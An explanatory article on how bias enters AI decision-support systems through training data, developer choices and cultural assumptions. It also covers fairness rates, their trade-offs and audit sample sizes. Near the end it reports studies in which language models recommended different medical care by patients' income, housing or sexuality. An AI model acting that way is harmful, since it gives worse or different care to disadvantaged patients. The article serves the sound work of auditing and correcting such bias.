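# Cultural, developer and data bias in AI decision support: how each arises and how to detect it

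## The three sources of bias and how to tell them apart

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, ranking, flag or advice to help them make a decision. Banks use such systems to screen loan applications, welfare agencies to pick out claims for review, and armed forces to identify possible targets. People call such a system biased when its recommendations favour some groups over others in a way that seems wrong. Bias in AI drew substantial attention from researchers only after 2010, according to *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026), a literature review, and researchers still use the word in different senses.

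Most explanations for a biased system take one of three forms: the records it learned from were skewed; the developers made a choice, such as what to predict or where to set a cut-off, that works against some group; or the system rests on a belief about normal life that holds in one society but not in another. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the wrong repair can take months and change nothing. Telling the explanations apart requires knowing how such a system is built.

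### From records to a decision

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows an imaginary loan-screening system from start to finish, and it makes a good running example. The bank begins with records of people, and somebody has to decide whether to include everyone in the state, everyone who has applied for a loan before, or everyone with a credit card. The bank describes each person by *features*, the inputs the system will use, such as income, debts and occupation. It also picks a *target*, the quantity the system will predict, which here is whether an applicant will pay a loan back. The *label* is the recorded value of the target for one past case, such as whether a particular borrower repaid.

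A bank can rarely measure creditworthiness directly, so it uses a repayment history or a credit score instead. A measurable quantity that stands in for an unmeasurable one is called a *proxy*. Researchers also use the word in a second sense. They call a postcode a proxy for race because it can reveal a person's race well enough that software with no access to race still sorts people by it.

Staff then prepare the records by estimating missing entries in credit histories and grouping detailed occupations into broad ones, so that every medical specialist becomes a "physician". In Suresh and Guttag's example, a bank with 1,000 records trains candidate models on 600, compares them on 100, and holds back 300 for a final test.

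Training is a search for a formula that reproduces the labels. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, write it like this:

$$f^* = \underset{f \in \Omega}{\arg\min} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of features of applicant $i$, $y_i$ is that applicant's label, and $\Omega$ is the family of formulas the developers allow, for example straight-line equations or neural networks of a given size. The search picks the formula in $\Omega$ with the smallest total squared error. That formula fits the labels whether or not they are true. A group with few records contributes little to the total, so the chosen formula can still predict poorly for that group.

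The trained formula gives each new applicant a score, say between 0 and 1. The developers choose a *threshold*, the score above which the system recommends approval. A loan officer considers the recommendation along with whatever else she knows, then decides. She may trust the recommendation too much, or only when it confirms her suspicions, so bias can also arise when people use the system.

### Three meanings of one word

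ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, describes statistical bias as a consistent numerical offset from the true value. If 10% of applicants default and the loan screen predicts 14% on average, the screen has a statistical bias of four percentage points. Measuring this bias doesn't require comparing groups of applicants.

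The same report defines "bias" on its own as a systematic difference in how a system treats some objects, people or groups compared with others. By this definition every useful classifier is biased, because a screening tool that treated all applicants alike would give them all the same answer. A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups, in recommendations or in errors, whatever its cause and whether or not it is fair.

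In ordinary speech, people use "bias" as an accusation. Hellström and colleagues cite the legal sense, which is judgement from preconceived notions rather than an impartial look at the facts. In their 1996 article on bias in computer systems, which most later schemes draw on, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased only if it discriminated both systematically and unfairly. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) trace the disagreement over definitions to motive. They find that engineers who want reliable systems use the neutral sense, while people who worry about discrimination use the value-laden one.

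Bias can mean error, disparity or unfairness, and one can occur without another. If two groups of applicants, A and B, both default at a rate of 10% and the screen predicts 14% for everyone, its predictions are wrong but show no disparity between the groups. If B instead defaults at 14% and A at 10%, and the screen predicts both rates correctly, there is a disparity but no error. Whether that disparity is also unfair depends on why B defaults more and on what a lender may properly take into account. ISO/IEC gives an example of unfairness without disparity, a policy of rejecting every candidate for a job. The policy treats all candidates the same, but qualified people would still call it unfair.

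Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a ranking may correlate with gender only because gender correlates with education, which may be a legitimate thing to rank on. Conversely, average outcomes can be equal across groups even when people from the protected group regularly rank below others with the same relevant qualifications. A disparity is therefore a reason to start investigating. From here on, we call it a *skew* only when somebody can say what norm it violates.

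### Definitions and a sorting rule

*Training-data skew* is bias that comes from who is in the training records or what is recorded about them. A *developer choice* is a decision developers make when building the system, such as what to predict, which inputs to use or where to set the threshold. A *cultural assumption* is one society's or group's belief about what is normal, relevant or good, which the system applies as if everyone held it.

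Given a skew, a simple rule sorts it by asking what would make it go away:

1. Keep the design and change the records. If other records would remove the skew, it is training-data skew.
2. Keep the records and change the design. If another design would remove it, it is a developer choice.
3. If the recommendations count as skewed only under a different view of what is normal or good, the source is a cultural assumption.

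"Other records" means the same fields, filled in for other people or more truthfully. "Another design" means any other choice the team could have made with those records, including the target, the features, the type of formula and the threshold.

Sometimes a bias comes from both the data and the developer's design choices. Hellström and colleagues describe a loan system that rejects applications it has classified as "approve" if its confidence falls below a fixed level. This affects groups with few records most, because less data usually means lower confidence. Suppose the bank requires 80% confidence, and the system is 90% confident about a typical applicant but 70% confident about an equally sound one from a small minority. It would reject only the second applicant. Collecting more records on the minority would probably fix this, as would sending uncertain cases to a loan officer instead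 of rejecting them automatically.

Detecting cultural assumptions takes a different kind of evidence, because a system can contain one and still pass every accuracy test. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a taxonomy of bias for AI designers, uses the example of depression questionnaires. Western clinicians developed and validated the common ones, which emphasize low mood and spoken sadness. In some East Asian and African cultures, people with depression more often report fatigue and bodily pain, so the questionnaires miss them. A model trained on the resulting diagnoses will match them closely, but the *reference standard*, the set of answers used to judge the system right or wrong, contains the same assumption as the training labels. In the taxonomy's set notation, this is $M \cap D \cap \neg S$, meaning that the pattern is in the model $M$ and the data $D$ but absent from the reality $S$ that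 both should describe, so comparing $M$ with $D$ cannot reveal it.

### The smile detector and the hiring model

The best-known example of why it matters to tell sources of bias apart involves two imaginary colleagues. In the original version, from *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an engineer notices that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects pictures of women until both sexes are equally represented and retrains the detector, which then performs better on women. Her co-worker has a dataset of job candidates and the ratings people gave them, and his model rarely predicts that a woman will be suitable. He also collects data on many more women, but his model behaves as it did before.

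Both the detector and the hiring model produced worse results for women, but for different reasons. The detector's labels were correct, but it had too few examples. The hiring model was trained on labels that reflected the raters' opinion of women, so adding records from the same raters repeated the bias.

A little algebra shows why volume cannot help him. Let $Y$ be a candidate's real suitability and $Y'$ the rating. Suppose the raters are right on average about men and take $b$ points off every woman. With enough records and a flexible enough formula, training on squared error brings the model close to the average rating of people who share the features $x'$:

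$$E[Y' \mid x'] = E[Y \mid x'] - b \cdot P(\text{woman} \mid x')$$

The penalty does not depend on the number of records, so adding more women to the dataset only lets the model estimate it more exactly. Removing the gender column does not fix the problem either, as long as other features (a women's college, a gap in employment) make $P(\text{woman} \mid x')$ higher for some candidates than for others. Random mistakes by the raters would be far less harmful because, as Suresh and Guttag note, random noise averages out given enough data, and the damage comes from errors that differ between groups.

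In their 2021 version, Suresh and Guttag replace the smile detector with a heart-attack detector that misses attacks in women, and keep the hiring model. The story is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often each situation occurs. It is also slightly too simple as a guide to diagnosing bias. If more data doesn't help, the cause may be a bad label, or it may be a design that applies one formula to everybody. For example, levels of HbA1c, the blood measure doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, appear to differ in complex ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes. A single model of diabetic complications is therefore unlikely to be the best model for any group, even if the records contain equal numbers of each. The co-worker would have to check how the ratings were produced before blaming them.

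A dataset can match the population the system will serve and still be biased. If pregnant people make up 5% of the adults in both a medical dataset and that population, the model will still probably be less robust for them because it has less data about them to learn from. Suresh and Guttag call this representation bias. It also counts as such under the sorting rule, since more records of pregnant patients would fix it.

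### How cultural assumptions get into a system

Bias can enter a system through its records or its design. Cultural assumptions usually enter through one of these, so a cultural bias is often also a data or developer bias.

In ISO/IEC's diagram of how the biases relate, human cognitive bias, meaning a slant in how people process information, leads to data bias or to bias from engineering decisions. One ISO/IEC example is a program that reads résumés and favours candidates with long, continuous service. Such a program marks down people who left work to care for someone, and a similar one may mark down casual workers with many short contracts. Somebody assumed that an unbroken career was normal. That assumption could have entered through the labels, if past recruiters shared it, or through the features, if a developer added "years of continuous service" because it seemed obviously desirable.

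The belief can also enter a system that has no training data. ISO/IEC warns that developers who write a system's rules by hand may write rules that fit themselves and not the people who will use it. The belief can also enter during evaluation, through the standard used to judge fairness. The standards bodies declined to define fairness in their report because ideas of it vary across cultures, generations, geographies and political opinions. Two auditors from different countries could measure the same disparity in the loan screen and disagree about whether it needs fixing.

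Some data faults don't come from anyone's beliefs, though. ISO/IEC gives the example of a broken sensor, which can feed false readings into a training set and cause bias that comes from the data alone.

A diagnosis of cultural bias is therefore incomplete unless it also identifies the form field, rule, label or measure of success through which the bias entered. Classifying bias without this information can lead to double counting. *What do we mean by "bias"?*, a guidance card on military ethics, lists cognitive, data, algorithmic, socio-cultural, ethical and temporal bias side by side. An auditor working down that list would find the Western depression questionnaire under both "data" and "socio-cultural", and might report the hospital's one problem as two. *The Gold in Bias* avoids this by keeping cultural bias as a separate class while also identifying where it enters, in data collection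 and feature design.

### Three boundary cases

The rule works cleanly on the smile detector. It has to work harder on the following, which turn up constantly in practice.

The loan screen might learn from the past decisions of loan officers, some of whom turned away women they would have accepted as men. Is such a label a data problem or a developer's? Hellström and colleagues sort biased labels by their origin. If the bank hires people to mark old applications "approve" or "do not approve", any prejudice they bring is annotator bias. If the bank reads the labels off decisions it really took, the prejudice is historical bias. For choosing a repair it is more useful to look at what else is in the files. Where the officers' decisions are the only outcome on record, only new or corrected records can help, and the skew belongs to the data. Where the same files show who repaid, the developers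 could have trained on repayment, and their choice of label is at least part of the cause. (Repayment has a defect of its own, since the bank observes it only for people it lent to.)

A proxy target can look like a data problem, but choosing it is a developer's decision. Courts in the United States have used risk scores such as COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will offend again. Data for such tools often include arrests as a measure of crime. Police patrol minority communities more heavily, so the same conduct leads to more arrests there, and COMPAS wrongly marked black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The arrest records can be accurate, and collecting ten times as many would not change the gap. The mistake is the developer's decision to treat arrests as crime, which resembles the decision to predict health costs when the hospital cared about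 health needs. Even-handed policing would have produced different records and a smaller gap, so under the first part of the rule the data are a source of bias as well. A development team cannot change past policing, but it can change the target, limit what the score is used for, or decline to build the tool.

Bias in categories is the hardest to trace to one source. Suppose a welfare screening form records household income and defines a household as the people who live at one address. A man who sends half his wages to parents in another town looks richer than he is, and a woman whose brother abroad pays her rent looks poorer. Collecting more of the same forms would repeat these errors, and redesigning the software couldn't recover information that was never collected. Better records would require a different question on the form, but whether the old question was wrong depends on what one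 considers a household. An official who thinks of a family as a couple and their children under one roof would see nothing to correct. The bias is therefore cultural, although it enters through the records.

*Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) describes a case of this kind from a Spanish national project on AI for diseases of old age. One study, on hearing loss, had sorted its participants by a standard list of occupations that had no entry for homemakers. When that category was added, 35% of the women and none of the men fell into it. Until then the dataset had misdescribed these women, and a check for missing women would not have found the problem because they were all in the data. Arias-Duart and colleagues class the omission as labelling bias, a form of measurement bias. That fairly describes where the omission occurred, but leaves out the assumption behind it that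 an occupation is paid work.

### What the existing taxonomies catch

Some audits classify bias in other ways. Arias-Duart and colleagues compared nine classification schemes and found broad agreement that bias can originate in the data, in the development of the model and in its use. Some schemes add an earlier stage for framing the problem or a later one for monitoring. The schemes don't agree on the names of the individual biases.

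Friedman and Nissenbaum's classification of bias is the oldest still in wide use. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, technical bias from technical constraints or considerations, and emergent bias from the way people use a finished system in a particular setting. The emergent class covers problems that develop over time, as when a loan-screening system works acceptably at first but goes wrong once the bank begins lending to a new population. A simple split between data and design has no place for such cases. However, the pre-existing class is too broad. Prejudice counts as pre-existing whether it enters the system through records of past decisions or through a designer's choice of inputs, and those need different fixes.

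Suresh and Guttag divide by stage of construction, and their 2021 version names seven sources:

- Historical bias is in the world, and perfect records would still carry it.
- Representation bias comes from sampling too little of some part of the population.
- Measurement bias comes from features or labels that stand in poorly for what they should measure.
- Aggregation bias comes from one model for groups that need different ones.
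- Learning bias comes from training aims that widen gaps. Developers who compress a model, for instance, can make it lose what it knew about rare cases first.
- Evaluation bias comes from tests that hide a group's errors. Dark-skinned women appear in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face benchmarks, so a system could fail them and still score well.
- Deployment bias comes from using a system for something other than its purpose, such as setting the length of a sentence with a score that predicts reoffending.

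This scheme is the most useful for choosing a repair because Suresh and Guttag tie each source of bias to a step that a team can change. They write the sampling step as a function $s$, the steps from real qualities to recorded features and labels as $r$ and $t$, the learned formula as $f$, the evaluation as $k$ and the human decision as $h$. Collecting more data changes $s$ but not $r$ or $t$, which is why it would not fix the hiring model's problem. A team that adjusts only $s$ implicitly assumes that $r$ and $t$ are acceptable.

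In Suresh and Guttag's list, measurement bias covers both the developer who picks arrests as a target and the police force that makes arrests unevenly, two cases that the sorting rule tries to separate. The list also has no category for cultural assumptions. They appear under several headings, most plainly under aggregation, where Suresh and Guttag describe a project on the Twitter posts of gang-involved young people in Chicago. General language tools misread the posts. Words that might look like a threat elsewhere were sometimes a local rapper's lyrics, and people from the community were needed to recognise them. Later work has mostly extended the list. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, adopt it and add two sources for systems whose own actions generate new data.

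ISO/IEC divides bias into human cognitive bias, data bias and bias from engineering decisions, with arrows showing that the first contributes to the other two. These categories are close to the three used here, but "cognitive" is an awkward name for cultural bias. ISO/IEC puts societal bias under that heading, alongside quirks of individual judgement such as confirmation bias. But the Spanish list of occupations could go on leaving out homemakers without anyone making a mistake in reasoning, because offices kept using it.

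Military systems have their own literature, with higher stakes and less public data. In a paper that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published for diplomats who negotiate over such systems, Blanchard and Bruun identify three sources of bias: society, data processing and algorithm development, and use. Two of their examples of bias from society treat a local norm as universal: software that identifies protected civilian buildings might take Western church architecture as the pattern for all of them, and software that estimates the effects of weapons might take the male body as the pattern for all bodies. A later SIPRI report, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, applies the scheme to decision support for targeting. Developers of these systems often need proxies, such as raised arms for surrender, and their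 own assumptions are most likely to affect the choice of proxy in wars where the enemy wears no recognisable uniform. The report also describes data drift, in which a long conflict changes how civilians move, or how many of them have disabilities, until the training data no longer match current conditions.

Blanchard and Bruun call society the ultimate source of bias in AI because it affects every stage. That may be nearly right about where bias originates, with ISO/IEC's broken sensor as an exception, but putting every bias in one class doesn't help anyone decide what to repair. Bode and Bhila, who apply Friedman and Nissenbaum's older classes to military decision support, make them more useful by combining them with four stages: data sets, design and development, use, and review after use. An investigator can then look for bias at each stage. In their example, a system treats every devout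 Muslim as an extremist. The bias begins as prejudice in the labels, developers can compound it with categories that are too rough, and users can then reinforce it if nobody corrects the system's output.

Surprisingly, the schemes disagree most about ordinary faults. The table classifies four faults in the loan screen under each scheme, based on the scheme's own examples or, where none fits, the nearest class.

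| Fault in the loan screen | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Suresh and Guttag | ISO/IEC | Blanchard and Bruun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few women in the records | pre-existing | representation | data | society |
| Labels from prejudiced loan officers | pre-existing | measurement | data | society or development |
| A proxy that fits one group badly | pre-existing or technical | measurement | engineering decisions | development |
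| The bank moves the screen to a new country | emergent | representation | no clear class | use |

Two auditors may thus find the same absence of women from the data, and one may call it "bias in society" while the other calls it "data bias". *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a law paper, uses "programming bias" for bias that arises when a system modifies itself as it interacts with users or takes in new data, though a reader would naturally take the phrase to mean a programmer's decision. The safest way to read any audit is to ignore its label for the source and check what the auditors changed and whether the disparity then grew or shrank.

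### Does "the data" hide a choice?

Many researchers distrust the whole category of data bias. In June 2020 the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote on Twitter that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased, and a bitter public argument followed. Suresh and Guttag do not call the statement false, but they object that it treats data as fixed and separate from the process that produced it. In that process, people decided whom to record, what to ask and which answers to keep. On this view, blaming the data excuses developers who could have acted otherwise.

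There is good evidence that developers' choices matter even when the data stay the same. In *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications*, Forde, Cooper and colleagues (2021) studied how a team chooses which of several trained models to deploy. Working with a deep-learning model for medical images, they found that the measure used to compare candidates could significantly bias the choice, with different consequences for different demographic groups. Examining only the training images would not have revealed this bias.

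A mathematical version of the objection goes further. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), a study of how to prove discrimination by software, divides the disparity of a screening algorithm into parts. Write $D$ for the disparity between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. Let $f$ be the true function for the outcome that matters, $g$ the function for the outcome the designer chose to measure, $h$ the version that uses only the inputs the designer chose, and $t$ the function that training finally delivers. Then

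$$D(t) = D(f) + [D(g) - D(f)] + [D(h) - D(g)] + [D(t) - D(h)]$$

The brackets contain the contributions of the outcome measure, the inputs and the training procedure, in that order. The remaining term, $D(f)$, is the structural disadvantage of one group relative to the other. The equation has no separate term for data. The last bracket includes the effect of a poor sample, because the sample is part of the design of the training procedure. If the bank trained on too few women, the resulting bias therefore counts as a flaw in the bank's training design.

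The algebra is sound, since the intermediate terms cancel, but the data category is still useful. The algebra groups causes by who controlled them, while the sorting rule groups them by what would help. The builders of the smile detector and the hiring model both contributed to the bias, but the smile detector needed more pictures and the hiring model needed different labels. Neither builder could have worked out what to do next from the label "design" alone. Suresh and Guttag, who press the objection, keep their own data categories for this reason. They say that the categories overlap and that one application can suffer from any combination of them. They also do not give a checklist of remedies, in case readers assume it is complete.

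*Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper on the LeCun dispute and others like it, distinguishes where a bias is located from who is morally or legally responsible for it, two questions that the participants conflated. The paper concludes that bias can arise at several stages, including data gathering, algorithm design and model building. The location alone does not establish who is to blame. For example, if a bank trained its screening system only on its own past customers, nearly all of them men, the system has training-data skew, which more records would correct. But the bank's managers chose those customers as the sample, and they can be asked why.

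## Measuring the difference in recommendations and in decisions

Auditors need to establish whether a disparity exists, how large it is and in which quantity before they ask whether it came from the records, the design or an assumption. A system can treat two groups alike by one measure and very differently by another. The disparity can also change between the software's recommendation and the person's decision, so careful auditors measure it in both.

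### Four rates and a worked example

Suppose a welfare agency uses software that flags some claims for a check. Somebody later establishes which claims really warranted one, and those answers become the reference standard. (They can be wrong too, which is a problem for anyone testing the training data.) Every claim now falls into one of four boxes. A flagged claim is a true positive (TP) if it warranted a check and a false positive (FP) if it did not. An unflagged claim is a false negative (FN) if it warranted a check and a true negative (TN) if it did not. Four rates follow:

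$$\text{flag rate} = \frac{TP+FP}{TP+FP+FN+TN} \qquad \text{true positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{false discovery rate} = \frac{FP}{TP+FP}$$

People often confuse the false positive rate with the false discovery rate. The false positive rate divides the number of mistaken flags by the number of claims that didn't warrant a check, while the false discovery rate divides it by the total number of flags. The flag rate is the easiest to measure, because you don't need to know which claims warranted a check.

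Suppose groups A and B have 500 claimants each. In A, 100 claims warrant a check, and the software flags 80 of those and 80 others. In B, 50 claims warrant a check, and the software flags 40 of those and 45 others.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 160/500 = 32% | 85/500 = 17% |
| True positive rate | 80/100 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 80/400 = 20% | 45/450 = 10% |
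| False discovery rate | 80/160 = 50% | 45/85 = 53% |

A claimant in A who has done nothing wrong is twice as likely to face a check as a similar claimant in B. A lawyer for the people in A would quote that figure. The agency would reply, also correctly, that the software flags the same share of the problem claims in each group, and that a flag on a claim from A is slightly more likely to be right than one on a claim from B.

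### Why the four rates cannot all match

The agency cannot make all four rows agree by fixing the software, because the groups have different *base rates*: 20% of claims in A warrant a check, compared with 10% in B. Even software that made no mistakes would flag 20% of claims in A and 10% in B.

The reason is simple counting. Let $p$ be the base rate in a group of $n$ people. The software catches $p \cdot n \cdot TPR$ of the claims that warrant a check, where $TPR$ is the true positive rate. If $FDR$ is the false discovery rate, each correct flag comes with $FDR/(1-FDR)$ mistaken ones. Dividing the mistaken flags by the $(1-p)n$ claims that were in order gives the false positive rate:

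$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{FDR}{1-FDR} \cdot TPR$$

For group A this is $0.25 \times 1 \times 0.8 = 20\%$, and for B it is $0.111 \times 1.125 \times 0.8 = 10\%$. If two groups have the same false discovery rate and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the software never flags a sound claim. The agency could make the false positive rates equal by flagging 90 sound claims in B instead of 45, but this would inconvenience 45 more innocent people and raise B's false discovery rate to 90/130, or 69%.

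*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) derives the same equation and uses it to explain the dispute over COMPAS, a score used in the US to predict reoffending. In the data behind that dispute, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the score has the same false discovery rate for both groups and catches the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate for black defendants must be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Some of the gap that critics found was therefore unavoidable once the score met the standard its defenders cared about. The gap can still be harmful, and the calculation assumes that the reoffending rates are accurate, although they count arrests.

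The conflict remains even if nobody turns COMPAS scores into yes-or-no decisions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) examines three conditions. *Calibration* means that in each group, 30% of the people who get a score of 0.3 turn out to be positive cases, and likewise for every other score. *Balance for the positive class* means that people who turn out to be positive cases get the same average score in both groups, and *balance for the negative class* means the same for people who turn out to be negative cases.

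A few lines of algebra show the conflict. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate $p$. Write $y$ for the average score of its positive cases and $x$ for the average score of the rest. Then $py + (1-p)x = p$, or

$$(1-p)\,x = p\,(1-y)$$

Balance requires $x$ and $y$ to be the same in both groups. With two different values of $p$, the only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which means the system never makes a mistake. If the base rates are equal, a system can satisfy all three conditions by giving everybody the same score, though such a score is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version: a system that nearly satisfies the conditions must be nearly perfect or have nearly equal base rates. The result holds for any method of scoring people, including a panel of human experts.

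An auditor has to choose which rate to prioritize, based on who should bear the mistakes. If a check means weeks without benefits, the false positive rate matters most, because it measures an honest claimant's risk of being flagged. If a flag brings help, such as an extra medical appointment, the main harm comes from a low true positive rate in one group, which means that many people in that group who need help are missed. Amsterdam had to choose among such measures for its welfare-screening model. Auditors should choose before looking at the results, because with four rates to pick from, somebody can usually find one that supports the answer they wanted.

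### How many people it takes

The table compares 1,000 people, but its rates are calculated from groups of very different sizes. The true positive rate in B is based on only 50 claims. A standard 95% confidence interval around the flag-rate gap of 15 percentage points runs from about 10 to 20 points, so that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The true positive rates are both 80%, but the interval around the gap between them runs from about –14 to +14 points, so the match could easily be due to chance. An auditor who reported that the software "finds problem claims equally well in both groups" would be claiming more than the data support.

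An auditor can work out in advance how much data she needs. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give the formula

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \left(\dfrac{\sigma_A^2}{q} + \dfrac{\sigma_B^2}{1-q}\right)}{(\tau - U_{tol})^2}$$

Here $q$ is the share of the sample that comes from group A, $\tau$ is the gap the auditor wants to detect, and $U_{tol}$ is the gap she will tolerate. The two $z$ values add up to about 2.8 if she accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. The variance $\sigma^2$ is $f(1-f)$ for the flag rate $f$ and $TPR(1-TPR)/p$ for the true positive rate. Dividing by $p$ makes the sample so large, because only people who truly warrant a check count toward the true positive rate.

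With the rates in the welfare example, equal numbers from each group and no tolerance, detecting a 10-point gap takes about 560 people for flag rates and about 3,800 for true positive rates. The difference in sample size is smaller where positive cases are more common. In an example with American census data on income, Singh and colleagues needed about 1.6 times as many people for the true positive rate as for the flag rate.

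Statistical tests are most likely to miss a real gap when the affected group is small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a gap of 15 points in simulated data and counted how often a test confirmed it. The test did so in about 9% of runs when the affected group had 5 people and in about 95% when it had 120. When a group is too small to test reliably, the paper recommends calling it "unresolved" rather than clear of bias, and turning to other evidence, such as which features the system uses and how group membership could influence the outcome. This is good advice for anyone auditing a system's treatment of, say, disabled migrants in a single city, where there may never be 120 cases.

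An agency that wants to show its system is fair has to meet a different burden of proof. The usual test assumes there is no gap and looks for evidence of one, so an audit of only 30 cases will nearly always "pass". Singh and colleagues suggest that internal auditors may prefer to reverse the hypotheses, assuming the gap is too large and calling the system fair only if the data rule that out.

### Running the same case twice

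If the software flags one group at a higher rate, the reason might be that claimants in A and B differ in income, rent, family size or something else. A *paired-input test* avoids this problem by comparing two versions of the same case. The auditor copies a case, changes a single attribute, such as the applicant's sex, and compares the software's recommendations for the two versions. Since everything else is the same, a consistent difference must come from the change. The test needs no reference standard, because both versions should get the same recommendation, whether or not that recommendation is correct.

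A difference in recommendations can be legitimate when the attribute matters to the decision. A doctor should consider different causes of abdominal pain in a woman of 30 and a man of 30. Auditors therefore need to write down beforehand which differences they would accept.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues published a large test of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that kept the clinical details but changed the patient's background, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), published by the researchers' own institution, Mount Sinai, reports that the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and no further tests more often for those described as low-income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible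 AI in healthcare*, a later paper that summarises the study, reports that the models more often directed patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. It also reports that mental health recommendations were about six to seven times as frequent for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups. The patterns appeared in all nine models and remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

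Answers within a pair can differ without bias, because language models draw their answers partly at random. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical model ten times on each of 16 invented cases without changing anything. The model's action differed in 8.7% of pairs of runs. The rate was 2.2% for decisions about whether to send patients to intensive care and 17.9% for decisions about whether to urge caution with controlled drugs, for which the researchers had given the model no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. If an auditor changes the patient's race and the answer changes in 9% of cases, this random variation, or *instability floor*, may account for all of those changes.

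The obvious remedy is to subtract the floor, but this hides real effects. Suppose a model recommends an opioid with probability $p_0$ for one version of a patient and $p_1$ for the other. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected flip rate is

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(f_0 + f_1) + (p_1 - p_0)^2, \qquad f_i = 2p_i(1-p_i)$$

where $f_0$ and $f_1$ are the floors for the two versions. The effect of the patient's identity enters only as a square. If one group gets opioids 10% of the time and the other 20%, the second group's rate is double the first's, yet the flip rate is 26% against an average floor of 25%. Almost anyone would dismiss that. The direction of the flips gives it away. In 1,000 such pairs, about 180 would flip towards the second group getting the drug and only 80 the other way, whereas random flips would split about evenly. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend a test that uses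 the direction for this reason.

Their argument does little to weaken the *Nature Medicine* result. Omar and colleagues re-ran 100 cases five times on each model and found no significant difference between repetitions, which doesn't rule out frequent changes in the recommendation for a single case. But they reported how often each group got a recommendation over many cases, and random changes alone wouldn't consistently lead to more scan recommendations for rich patients.

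Later studies have been less uniform. Members of the same team applied the design to gastroenterology patients in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) and to 100 synthetic emergency cases in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026). *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) found gaps between combinations of sex and race when language models sorted emergency patients by urgency.

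The most thorough follow-up on race and sex found almost no differences between patients. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations on six acute-pain cases, and most of those configurations on another 50 cases written by clinicians. They varied the patient's race and sex in each case, using four races and two sexes, and compared every version with the one about a White man. Of the 1,386 comparisons, about 69 would be expected to look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. No comparison was significant after correction for multiple testing.

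The study set limits on how large the differences could be, rather than only reporting that none was significant. Every gap in pain ratings was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale, and smaller than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons on the clinicians' cases. The evidence for opioids was weaker, and the first part of the study couldn't rule out differences of around 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient. The same White male patient got the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another, although the configurations also differed in software and prompt format.

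These results conflict less than they seem to, because the striking figures from Omar and colleagues concern income, housing and sexuality, which Young and Matthews did not vary. Young and Matthews also cite an audit of emergency triage, checked against patients' later outcomes, that found harmful changes in priority for homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use but none for race, language or insurance. The results do conflict on race, since Omar and colleagues found differences for patients labelled as Black. The tasks and models were different, and developers may have trained newer models harder to avoid bias about race than about homelessness. The training explanation fits the pattern, but nobody has tested it here. The proprietary models in the 2026 study were each company's smaller ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the result may not apply to the largest.

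### What a name carries, and what it leaves out

To vary race, an auditor has to signal it in the text, and labour economists have long used names to do this. In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent American employers résumés that differed only in the name, and the White-sounding names got more callbacks. But a name like Emily Walsh or Lakisha Washington may also signal age, class and religion, so if the answers differ, the auditor can't tell which signal caused it. With only one name per group, she also can't rule out that the difference comes from something odd about that particular name. To guard against this, Young and Matthews used two names per group on their own cases and ten on the clinicians' cases.

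Stating the race outright avoids the ambiguity of names, but developers train models to handle race carefully, so a label such as "a Black woman" might prompt a guarded answer where a name would not. Young and Matthews expected names to reveal a disparity that labels hid, but they found no disparity with either.

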